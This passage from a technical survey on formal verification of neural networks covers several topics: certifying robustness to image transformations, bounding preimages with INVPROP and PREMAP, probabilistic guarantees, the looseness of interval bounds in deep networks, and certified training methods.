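FGV split the range of angles into a million pieces per photograph and certified only 23% of photographs. Using ten times as many pieces took 443 seconds and certified no more. This is odd, because a piece that shrinks to a single angle produces a single image, on which IBP is exact. Rounding may be one cause, since a rotation of 0.00002° moves a point near the edge of a photograph by only a few millionths of a pixel, close to the limit of what 32-bit numbers can represent there.

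On networks trained for FGV, intervals do much better. For digits rotated by up to 30°, FGV certified 94.2% in 0.002 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 94.3% in 0.17 seconds. For photographs rotated by up to 10°, both tools certified about 63% in about one second. On a larger network that sorts photographs into 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, while the network classified 59% of the unrotated images correctly.

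Translation has two parameters, so the pieces are squares. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, 100 squares with sides of 0.2 pixels were enough to certify 98% of the digits. But combining rotation, scaling, translation in two directions and brightness gives five parameters, and with ten pieces for each, that would take 100,000 proofs per image.

### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which is a convolution. Suppose the image is (1 − t) times the original plus t times a fully blurred copy. Every pixel is then linear in t, so the images form a line segment, and an affine layer represents them exactly. For example, if the full blur averages three neighbouring pixels, a row with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes

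0, t/3, 1 − 2t/3, t/3, 0.

A box bounds each pixel separately, so it would allow the middle pixel to darken while its neighbours stay black. If the parameter is the width of the blur, the averaging weights depend nonlinearly on the width, and the verifier needs linear upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value, as it does for rotation.

### Generated images and camera motion

No formula describes how snow or wear on a road sign changes a picture. One alternative is to train a generative model, a network that produces images, and place it in front of the classifier. The verifier then bounds the two as a single network, with a set of the generator's input codes as the input region.

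A benchmark on distribution shift in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a generator network to model changes to images of digits. The generator takes an image and a short code for the change, and outputs the changed image. The region to verify is a ball of codes around an average change, which another network predicts for that image. Of the 72 properties, 64 hold and 8 do not, and six tools settled all of them. A simple baseline with tuned slopes but no branch and bound proved 53 of the 64 that hold.

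Another benchmark models an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. A generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, which the controller takes as input. The verifier must prove that the controller's output stays close to that of a linear model. The combined network has only four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 properties, of which 59 hold.

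For a third benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate should be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample shows that the two distances differ too much, but not which network is wrong, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

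MetaRoom, also in the competition, covers the motion of a robot's camera indoors. Its images are projections of a dense cloud of points measured in a room, so the camera's position determines every pixel. The camera moves along one axis or rotates about another, by as little as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°. At that size, covering one centimetre would take 500 proofs per image.

The competition version of MetaRoom gives the verifier a lower and an upper limit for each pixel instead of the camera's position, so the input set is again a box. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. Those counterexamples may be images that no camera position produces, so they do not show that the classifier fails under camera motion.

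DeepG's correction step would not work directly on these projections because it needs a Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Each pixel shows the nearest point of the cloud, so its value can jump when another point becomes the nearest.

### When the transformation is itself a model

A proof covers the images that the formula or generator produces, which can differ from what a camera records. The rotation formula fills the corners of the image with black, while a tilted camera would show more of the scene there. Saving a digitally rotated image can also move it outside the verified region, because files usually store each pixel as one of 256 levels, and rounding to these levels changes a value by up to 0.002. Widening DeepG's bounds by 0.002 on each side accounts for this rounding.

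Errors in a transformation's formula can be hard to notice. The lightness layer in Mohapatra and colleagues' paper has the wrong signs in one term. As printed, it turns a pixel grey if its lightness is 0.5, even when the lightness does not change. A verifier given this layer would still be sound, but its proofs would be about the wrong images. Setting the lightness change to zero and checking that the layer returns the original image would reveal the mistake.

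A generator has to be checked empirically. The proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, and it can fail because of generated images that never occur, even if the classifier is right on every real image. Shearing has an exact formula, so one could measure how far the benchmark's generator is from it. For snow or wear, the generator can only be compared with photographs, and a sample of photographs cannot show that it covers every case.

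## Which inputs lead to a given output, and how probable are they?

The proofs so far start from a set of inputs and enclose the outputs. The reverse problem starts from a set of outputs and encloses its preimage, which is all inputs in the region whose outputs fall in the given set. Researchers have tried to invert neural networks since at least 1990. More recently, they have used preimages to find the states from which a system with a neural controller would collide with an obstacle, a task called backward reachability.

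If every input in the region is equally likely, the probability of an output set is its preimage's share of the region's volume. Computing preimages exactly is #P-hard, as Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. That is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem, so most methods enclose the preimage instead.

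### Enclosing the preimage from both sides

On the input square, the small network's output y is the largest of 0, 2·x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The preimage of y ≥ 1.5 is therefore the strip x1 ≥ 0.75 and two small triangles beside it, where x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 is at least 1.5. The triangles extend left to x1 = 0.5, the smallest value of x1 in the preimage. The preimage covers 9/64 of the square, or about 0.14.

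Back-substitution gave 2·x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2, using α = 1 in the lower bound. Each side yields a set:

- If 2·x1 ≥ 1.5, then y ≥ 1.5. Every point with x1 ≥ 0.75 is in the preimage, so this is an inner set.
- If y ≥ 1.5, then x1 + 2 ≥ 1.5. Every point of the preimage has x1 ≥ −0.5, so this is an outer set.

The inner set covers 0.125 of the square and the outer set 0.75. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *PREMAP* that the method extends to any output set described by linear inequalities. They add an output neuron for each inequality, bound that neuron from above and below, and intersect the resulting half-spaces with the input region.

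The best slopes for this purpose differ from the best slopes for a worst-case bound. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound on y is 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum, but the inner set is empty because 0 is below 1.5. With α = 1 for both, the worst-case bound falls to −2, but the inner set is the largest that one pair of slopes can give. Setting α = 1 for one neuron and α = 0 for the other gives two more inner sets, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5, and the union of all three is exactly the preimage.

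### INVPROP: feeding the output constraint back

The derivation of the outer set x1 ≥ −0.5 uses the condition y ≥ 1.5 only at the last step. The hidden bounds l = −2 and u = 2 are still computed over the whole input square, including inputs that cannot produce y ≥ 1.5. INVPROP, introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023), also uses the condition to tighten the hidden bounds.

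It does this with a dual variable γ ≥ 0. For any input in the preimage, 1.5 − y is zero or negative, so

x1 ≥ x1 + γ(1.5 − y) ≥ x1 + γ(1.5 − x1 − 2) = (1 − γ)·x1 − 0.5γ.

Every γ gives a valid lower bound on x1 over the preimage, and γ = 1 gives the best one, −0.5. INVPROP uses gradient ascent to find good values of γ and the slopes α. Setting γ = 0 recovers ordinary bound propagation.

Now that x1 is at least −0.5 for every relevant input, z1 and z2 are at least −1.5 instead of −2. The upper lines become tighter, and back-substitution gives y ≤ (8/7)·x1 + 12/7, so x1 ≥ −0.19. Further rounds raise this lower bound to 0.01 and then 0.13, and it approaches 1/3. The outer set's share of the square falls from 0.75 toward 0.33. No convex outer set can cover less than 0.25 of the square, because the smallest convex set that contains the preimage is x1 ≥ 0.5.

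In ordinary bound propagation, a layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one pass through the layers in order is enough. An output constraint makes them depend on later layers too, so INVPROP cycles through the network until the bounds stop improving. For a controller unrolled over ten time steps, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds shrank the intervals of one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the outer set by four orders of magnitude.

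"Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages" compares INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programs, on two controllers. For the first controller, the paper estimates the volume of the true preimage from a million samples.

| Controller | Method | Outer set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, ten steps | ReBreach-LP with input splitting | 4,021 times the preimage | 42.9 |
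| | INVPROP | 1.46 times the preimage | 17.9 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | ReBreach-LP | volume 64 | 11.8 |
| | ReBreach-LP, 15,625 partitions | volume 0.064 | 662.2 |
| | INVPROP | volume 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

Kotha and colleagues report a 257-fold improvement on the quadrotor, but the two smallest volumes in their results differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of these figures must be wrong.

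Another test used a two-input network meant to detect inputs unlike its training data. The task was to enclose the preimage, the set of inputs that the network treats as familiar. An exact mixed-integer solver took 1,562 seconds to find an outer set 1.47 times as large as the preimage. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds, but its set was 4.39 times as large as the preimage. When Kotha and colleagues split the input region into quadrants, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio fell to 1.14. This result could be tighter than the exact solver's because the solver's set was convex and the preimage was not.

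Output constraints also help with ordinary verification. To prove that y is at most 2.5 in the small network, INVPROP can assume that y ≥ 2.5. This restricts the inputs to the strip x1 ≥ 0.5, as Clip-and-Verify does, and the tighter bounds there contradict the assumption. This does not violate the convex relaxation barrier, because assuming y ≥ 2.5 splits the problem into two cases, and the property already holds when y < 2.5.

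Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested 50 images on each of four digit classifiers. The total number proved robust rose from 149 to 154. On an object detection network with 167,000 neurons, they refined only the last two hidden layers, because the time needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the depth. α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 of the 116 harder properties for this network, and INVPROP added 6. These gains are small compared with those on controllers, where the input region is large and the output constraint excludes most of it.

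### PREMAP: splitting to gain volume

INVPROP computes outer sets. PREMAP computes both inner and outer sets and refines them by splitting, much as branch and bound does. A worst-case verifier splits the piece with the lowest output bound, whereas PREMAP splits the piece with the largest difference in volume between the preimage and its approximation. The table shows this process on the small network. Each number is a share of the square, and the preimage's true share is 0.141.

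| Splits | Inner sets | Outer sets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| x1 at 0 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| first neuron on or off | 0.133 | 0.375 |
| both neurons on or off | 0.141 | 0.141 |

PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling points and counting how many fall inside a set. Because a count changes in jumps, gradient steps cannot improve it, so PREMAP replaces each yes-or-no count with a sigmoid of the linear bound's value at that point and tunes the slopes α to raise or lower the total. It also uses this smoothed score to choose which input to split. Early inner sets are often empty, so a plain count would score every split zero, but the smoothed score can still rank splits by how close they bring the bound to the preimage. Splitting by the smoothed score needed 43.6% fewer polytopes on average for inner sets, and 51.0% less time, than an earlier rule based on plain volume.

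The final approximation is a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues measure it by its coverage, the ratio of its volume to that of the preimage. An exact method took 3,175 seconds on average to describe the preimages of a small vehicle-parking network, using 13 polytopes. PREMAP took 1.1 seconds and used 4 polytopes for an inner approximation with a coverage of 0.945. For nine small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes, while PREMAP's inner approximations averaged 10.8 seconds and 15 polytopes, with a coverage of 0.908.

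PREMAP was also compared with a newer version of INVPROP that computes inner sets as well as outer ones. The networks control a cart balancing a pole, a lunar lander, and an aircraft joining a formation. PREMAP stopped once coverage reached 0.75 for inner sets or 1.25 for outer sets.

| Controller | Method | Inner coverage | Seconds | Outer coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | INVPROP | 0.760 | 19.8 | 1.119 | 224.7 |
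| | PREMAP | 0.766 | 13.3 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Lunar lander | INVPROP | 0.756 | 325.2 | 1.378 | 358.4 |
| | PREMAP | 0.759 | 8.1 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
| Aircraft | INVPROP | 0.441 | 360.7 | 1.876 | 361.2 |
| | PREMAP | 0.765 | 12.7 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

INVPROP computes tighter hidden-layer bounds, while PREMAP chooses its splits better. On the vehicle-parking network, INVPROP's outer sets were slightly tighter than PREMAP's and took less time to compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

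For images, PREMAP splits neurons instead of inputs and gives each split condition a multiplier, as β-CROWN does. On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, it approximated the set of correctly classified images within ε = 0.09 of an original image. The inner approximation covered 0.165 of this set without the multipliers and 0.751 with them.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which extends PREMAP to convolutional networks. PREMAP gives priority to splitting neurons that divide the samples evenly, regardless of how much the split would tighten the bounds, while PREMAP2 gives priority to neurons whose relaxation is loose. PREMAP2 also uses each split to tighten the bounds of earlier layers and draws new samples when a piece has too few. It was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on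 the control tasks. In tests where an attacker may change every pixel in a small rectangle, it finished three times as many non-trivial cases within the time limit.

### From volumes to probabilities

An inner set gives a lower bound on the probability of an output, and an outer set gives an upper bound. For uniform inputs to the small network, the two linear sets without splits prove that the probability of y ≥ 1.5 is between 0.125 and 0.75. PREMAP uses inner sets to prove properties such as "the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of the region". It proved this 90% property for the pole controller in 12.1 seconds with 11 polytopes, and for the lunar lander in 429.5 seconds with 120 polytopes.

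These proofs depend on the volumes of the polytopes. The sets are sound no matter how few samples PREMAP uses, because sampling only guides the choice of slopes and splits. But exact volumes take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and PREMAP's verification algorithm uses an estimated volume to check the 90% threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantees as exact, whereas Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that volumes computed from samples are not exact.

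On a digit at ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error. Every point inside the polytopes is certainly safe, but a thin part of the region outside them that no sample hit could still contain an adversarial example, so the result does not prove robustness.

PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals to its volume estimates. It resamples at random from its existing samples, for example 1,000 times, recomputes the volume each time, and reports the spread. With 2,000 samples per piece, the 90% intervals were less than one percent wide on most tasks.

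It can also weight the samples when some inputs are more likely than others. If a few samples carry nearly all the weight, the estimate becomes unreliable. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weight is spread. If ten of 2,000 samples share all the weight equally, the effective size is 10.

### Sound bounds on a probability

Other methods bound the probability of a given output without computing its preimage. For the stated input distribution, a sound lower bound is never above the true probability, and a sound upper bound is never below it.

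PROVEN, which Lily Weng and colleagues published in 2019, combines linear bounds on the network with concentration inequalities. These inequalities limit how often a sum of many independent random terms strays far from its average. Suppose the linear lower bound on a margin is 20 at the original image and has a weight of +1 or −1 on each of 784 pixels. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the worst-case margin is 20 − 78.4 = −58.4, so ordinary verification fails. Now let the pixel changes be random and independent, with an average of zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the bound falls by at least s is at most

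exp(−s²/(2 · 784 · 0.1²)) = exp(−s²/15.68).

For s = 20, this is less than 10^−11. The result is proven, since the linear bound holds for every input and the inequality is a theorem. But it assumes that the pixel changes are random and independent, whereas an attacker chooses them.

Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues used semidefinite programs for a similar purpose in 2019. They start from an ellipsoid that contains the random input with at least a given probability, and compute a second ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first. The output then lies in the second ellipsoid with at least the same probability. For example, let the small network's inputs be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3. They lie in the disc of radius 1 with probability 0.989, and the semidefinite bound on that disc is y ≤ 2. So y exceeds 2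 with probability at most 0.011. The true probability is about 0.0014, because most inputs outside the disc also give y ≤ 2.

Probabilistic star sets, which Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced in 2023, give the coefficients of a star set a probability distribution. Exact splitting at each unstable neuron produces stars whose probabilities can be summed. With uniform inputs to the small network, the star with both neurons on contributes 7/64 to the probability of y ≥ 1.5. The two stars with one neuron on contribute 1/64 each, and the star with both off contributes nothing. To save time, the method can drop unlikely stars and add their whole probability to the upper bound. Dropping one star with a single neuron on would give bounds of 0.125 and 0.375.

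David Boetius and colleagues apply branch and bound directly to probabilities by splitting the input region and bounding the output on each piece. Pieces proven to satisfy the property raise the lower bound on the probability, and pieces proven to violate it reduce the upper bound. For the small network, we can cut the input region into eight equal strips along x1. Linear bounds prove y ≥ 1.5 on the rightmost strip and y < 1.5 on the five leftmost, so the probability lies between 0.125 and 0.375. Cutting the two undecided strips along both inputs narrows the range towards 9/64. Like other methods that divide the input region, this works best with few inputs.

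### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* passes an approximate distribution through the network. A matrix A turns a distribution over values into probabilities for a few classes, such as negative, zero and positive. A matrix G, the pseudo-inverse of A, turns class probabilities back into a distribution by spreading each class's probability evenly over the values in that class. The abstract transformer for a layer applies G, then the layer, then A.

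In the paper's first example, two inputs take whole-number values from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two neurons both compute their sum. The method finds that both neurons output 0 with probability 4/7 and are positive with probability 3/7, which is exact. Errors appear when the distribution within a class is uneven. In the small network, each on/off combination has probability 1/4. Spreading the positive values evenly over [0, 2] gives a probability of 0.30 for y ≥ 1.5 and 0.70 for y < 1.5, but the true values are 0.14 and 0.86. The estimates can therefore be too high or too low, so they are not sound upper or lower bounds. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* contrasts the safe worst-case results of classical abstract interpretation with the average-case results of its own framework.

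Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) propose two alternatives to grids in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*. The first replaces each cluster of inputs with its centre and runs the network on that. If the small network's whole square is one cluster, its centre is the origin and the method predicts y = 0 with certainty. The second fits a smooth curve to the distribution and carries it through each layer. Their example fits three bell curves to 13 points, but the printed curves are about ten times as high as the data. The example's layer also doubles its input, which should halve the density's height, but their formula omits this factor. They demonstrate both methods only on toy examples.

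### Bounds that hold only with high confidence

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) introduced PT-LiRPA in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. It runs the network on random inputs from the region, takes each neuron's lowest and highest sampled values as l and u, and builds the usual linear bounds from them. These intervals are narrower than proven ones, but they may miss values that the neuron can reach.

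The number of samples comes from a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks. For an upper bound alone, 459 random inputs are enough to be 99% confident that at most 1% of further random inputs give an output above the largest one seen. This result does not limit how far above it those outputs can be, so Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory, which estimates extremes from the shape of a distribution's tail, to bound the size of the error.

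The sampled bounds can make the relaxation invalid. In the small network, 459 samples of z1 typically reach only about 1.87, although z1 can be 2. If the samples give the interval [−1.87, 1.87], the upper line has height 1.935 at z = 2, below the ReLU's true output of 2. The bound on y becomes x1 + 1.87, which happens to remain valid here because the true maximum of y is 2.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron that adds up 784 independent pixel changes, each uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest value in 459 samples is typically about 5, while an attacker can reach 78.4. Samples this far from the maximum contain little information about it, so it is difficult to estimate from the tail. The small fraction of inputs that the guarantee leaves out can include the ones an attacker would choose.

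Marzari and colleagues report that, at a confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified values of ε up to 3.31 times as large as those from randomized smoothing and 2.26 times as large as those from PROVEN, two earlier probabilistic approaches. The values were also up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers such as α-CROWN, but those verifiers give a different guarantee. A worst-case certificate covers every input in the region, while PT-LiRPA's certificate can be false. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal verification, for instance on competition problems where the best verifiers reach no conclusion. They argue that a worst-case verifier rejects a whole region because of a single adversarial input, however unlikely that input is. This is a good argument when disturbances are random, as with sensor noise, but not when someone is searching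 for such an input.

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, also gives statistical guarantees instead of certain ones, in this case for preimages. It trains a random forest, a collection of randomized decision trees, to propose boxes of inputs expected to satisfy a property, then refines the boxes by sampling again. The guarantees concern how much of the preimage the boxes cover and how few violations they contain. A box from RF-ProVe may therefore include inputs that violate the property, unlike PREMAP's inner sets.

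## Why do the bounds grow loose in deep and wide networks?

Two kinds of error loosen the bounds as a network grows. The first, the dependency problem, occurs when a method ignores how neurons depend on one another and so allows combinations of values that no input produces. The second, relaxation error, occurs when the lines or triangle around an unstable ReLU include points that are not on its graph. IBP makes only the first error, because it computes a ReLU's exact output interval from its input interval. Zonotopes and back-substitution handle linear layers exactly, so their bounds start to loosen at the unstable ReLUs.

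### Forgotten dependence

The small network's first layer, divided by √2, maps (x1, x2) to ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2). Applying this layer twice returns the original input, so a stack of 20 such layers maps the square [−1, 1]² to itself. IBP multiplies the radius of each interval by 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers it bounds each output by ±1,024.

The error starts at the second layer, where IBP assumes that both values can reach √2 at once. A zonotope returns the exact square.

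Width also loosens the bounds. If a neuron has n inputs with the same radius and weights of size 1/√n, IBP multiplies that radius by n · 1/√n = √n, which is 32 for n = 1,024. Some matrices of this size have entries of ±1/32 and are their own inverse. Two layers that use such a matrix can return their input unchanged while IBP's radius grows by a factor of 1,024, which took 20 layers in the network of width 2.

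These matrices are special, but random weights behave in much the same way, as Yuhao Mao, Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues show in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and 0.01 means that its box is 100 times too wide.

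For a network of two linear layers with d hidden neurons and random, normally distributed weights, the tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for d = 500. The weight from an input to an output of the whole network is a sum of d products with random signs, so its size grows like √d. IBP uses the sum of their absolute values, which grows like d.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does because the loss of tightness compounds across layers. If a linear network has L layers and at least d neurons in each hidden layer, its tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down. A six-layer network of width 500 therefore has a tightness of at most 0.056³, so IBP's box is more than 5,000 times too wide before training starts. Rescaling the initial weights does not improve the tightness, because it changes IBP's box and the tightest possible box by the same factor.

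For ReLU networks, Mao, Müller and colleagues measure tightness on an infinitesimal region around one input. Such a region normally contains no unstable neurons, so the measure captures the effect of forgotten dependence without relaxation error. In the small network, both neurons are on near (0.5, 0), where y = 2·x1 and IBP gives twice the necessary width, so the tightness is 0.5. Near (0, 0.5), only the first neuron is on, so no route cancels another and the tightness is 1. On a small digit classifier, the measure differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% on average for ε up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

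### Relaxation error

The upper line of an unstable ReLU is at most −ul/(u − l) above the graph. This maximum gap is 1 for each hidden neuron of the small network.

The gap depends on how far the bounds extend past zero. If the neuron's input interval has midpoint c and radius r, the gap is (r² − c²)/(2r) when r is larger than |c|, and 0 otherwise. With c = 1, the gap is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4.

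Wider bounds thus both enlarge the gaps of neurons that are already unstable and make more neurons unstable. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose values of c are spread evenly from −10 to 10. At r = 1, about 10 neurons are unstable and their gaps add up to 3.3. Doubling the radius to r = 2 makes about 20 neurons unstable and quadruples the total gap to 13.3.

This error widens the bounds of the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable there. As a rough model, suppose every layer is like the one above, with weights of ±0.1 into the next. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the gaps add r²/6 to the next layer's radius. If the contributions from earlier layers keep the radius at r, the new radius is r + r²/6. A radius of 0.5 then grows to about 1.05 after seven layers, whereas a radius of 1 grows to about 8. Real networks do not follow this formula, since errors from earlier layers can shrink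 or cancel. But the model shows how a modest increase in ε can make the bounds too loose to be useful.

### What training with intervals changes

Both errors depend on the weights, so training can keep them small. If two paths from an input to an output cancel, they add to IBP's radius without affecting the prediction. Training on IBP's bounds penalizes such paths.

IBP is exact for two linear layers only if, for every input and output, the product of the weights has the same sign along every path between them. The small network violates this condition because x2 reaches y with weight +1 through one neuron and −1 through the other. The condition is restrictive. If no weight is zero and the two weight matrices multiply to a 500-by-500 matrix, only 999 of its 250,000 signs are free.

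Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and under assumptions about the gradients, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the input region does not reduce tightness. On a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, training with IBP at larger ε raised tightness to 0.98, while training on adversarial examples hardly changed it.

In convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with IBP, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers. Making a seven-layer network up to 16 times wider than usual kept raising the share, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Tightness at initialization falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width, so a deeper network needs stronger regularization to compensate.

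Narrow layers can also loosen the bounds. Suppose a network projects a large input onto 100 random directions and then reconstructs it. Inputs that lie in the span of those directions come back unchanged, but IBP multiplies the radius of the input box by about 64, and even the smallest box containing all the outputs is about 8 times as wide as the input box. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by copying each value.

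Extra width raised certified accuracy in most of the tests on standard benchmarks. The paper claims an improvement in all settings, but in its own results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, doubling the width of an IBP-trained network lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%.

### Three points that defeat every network

Training cannot make IBP exact on everything. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, by Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev, considers three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network should give a positive output at the middle point and a negative output at the other two. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so the regions around them stay separate for every radius below 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify the regions correctly at all of these radii, but no ReLU network of any shape lets IBP prove all of them.

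The proof has two steps:

1. The output has to be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at both points.
2. If a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, then IBP on some interval strictly between those inputs includes that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore gets bounds that contain 0, and IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there.

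The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive for every x between −1 and 1, but IBP can prove this on the interval from −r to r only when r is below 0.5. IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately, as if both could equal r at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r.

A steeper network does better. For a number s between 0 and 1, consider

1 − ReLU(x − 1 + s)/s − ReLU(−x − 1 + s)/s.

Both ReLUs are off when x is between −(1 − s) and 1 − s, so IBP makes no error there. It proves the middle region for every r below 1 − s/2 and the outer regions for every r below 1. With s = 0.1, it succeeds for every r below 0.95. IBP can handle any radius below 1 if s is small enough, but no single s works for all of them.

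*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and every error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and has tight IBP bounds. For every box in the region, IBP's lower and upper bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. The construction cuts the function into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds each slice from steep bumps whose sum it clips to [0, 1]. Clipping limits IBP's error in each slice to the slice's height, and only four slices can contribute any error.

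The two theorems are compatible because the network in the positive result depends on δ. In the three-point problem, the output must approach 0 at the edges of the middle region. However small δ is, some points have an output within δ of 0, and IBP may fail at those points.

The theorem of Mirman and colleagues does not fully explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although they present it as an explanation. It needs regions of different classes that come arbitrarily close to each other, whereas certified accuracy uses one fixed ε. If there is any gap between the two classes' regions around the training images, a continuous function can be 1 on one class's regions and −1 on the other's, and the positive theorem then gives a network on which IBP certifies every region. That network may be far too large to build, because its bumps sit on a grid, and even two cells per input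 dimension would mean 2^3072 cells for a CIFAR-10 image.

The number of layers matters too. Mirman and colleagues prove that IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer as robust at radius α on a row of 2/α + 5 points (rounded up) that are 2 apart and alternate between two classes. For α = 0.5, the row has nine points. The limit comes from IBP, because one-hidden-layer networks can classify such points robustly.

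The bounds also depend on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks for the function that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. On that interval, IBP gives the exact range [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other. If a certifiable network exists for a task, training has to find it among all the networks that compute nearly the same function.

### Why the loosest bound trains best

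Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss over a whole input region instead of the loss at the original input. Gowal and colleagues did this with IBP in 2018. They started with the ordinary loss, gradually shifted weight to the IBP loss, and increased ε from 0 over many passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this gave 49.49% accuracy on unmodified images and 32.04% certified accuracy, which Baader and colleagues list as the best certified result reported at the time.

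Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained one digit classifier with several bounds and found that tighter bounds gave worse results, even though they exaggerate the loss less. They first measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network as the area under its curve of certified share against ε, so a higher score means a tighter bound. The last column is the share of digits certified at ε = 0.3 after training with that bound.

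| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ and Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Symbolic intervals are provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so the best weights for IBP would certify at least as many images with symbolic intervals. When training with symbolic intervals certifies fewer images than training with IBP, the cause must be that training did not find the best weights.

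Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make the search harder. One is discontinuity, which affects CROWN, CROWN-IBP and symbolic intervals. CROWN's area rule switches the slope α from 1 to 0 when u falls below |l|. Changing the bias added to both hidden neurons of the small network from 0.001 to −0.001 makes CROWN's lower bound on y jump from −1.998 to 0, although the true minimum is 0 in both cases. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, which does not show whether a jump is nearby.

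The other property is sensitivity, or how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. If the loss curves sharply, the gradient poorly predicts the loss after a step of normal size. DeepZ's lines change continuously with l and u, so discontinuity cannot explain its low score, and Jovanović and colleagues attribute such cases to sensitivity. IBP is continuous and has low sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues also modified existing relaxations to repair one property and found that the change often worsened another.

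If optimization is the obstacle to training with tight bounds, a better optimization method should let them match looser ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes.

The tightness scores in the table also come from a network that had not been trained for certification. IBP's bounds are the loosest on that network, but IBP training changes a network so that IBP's boxes are often close to the smallest possible ones.

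### Training on part of the region

IBP training achieves this but greatly reduces accuracy, so recent methods rely less on IBP over the full region. SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an attack to find an adversarial example within the region and then applies IBP to a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the IBP loss on the full region and the ordinary loss at an adversarial example.

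Neither training loss is a sound upper bound, but this is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. Researchers use complete verifiers based on branch and bound for this check.

IBP-R, the method that penalizes the triangle's area, trains on adversarial examples from a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be certified. It uses IBP only to compute the bounds l and u for the penalty. De Palma and colleagues drop the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, since tight bounds cannot help prove a false property.

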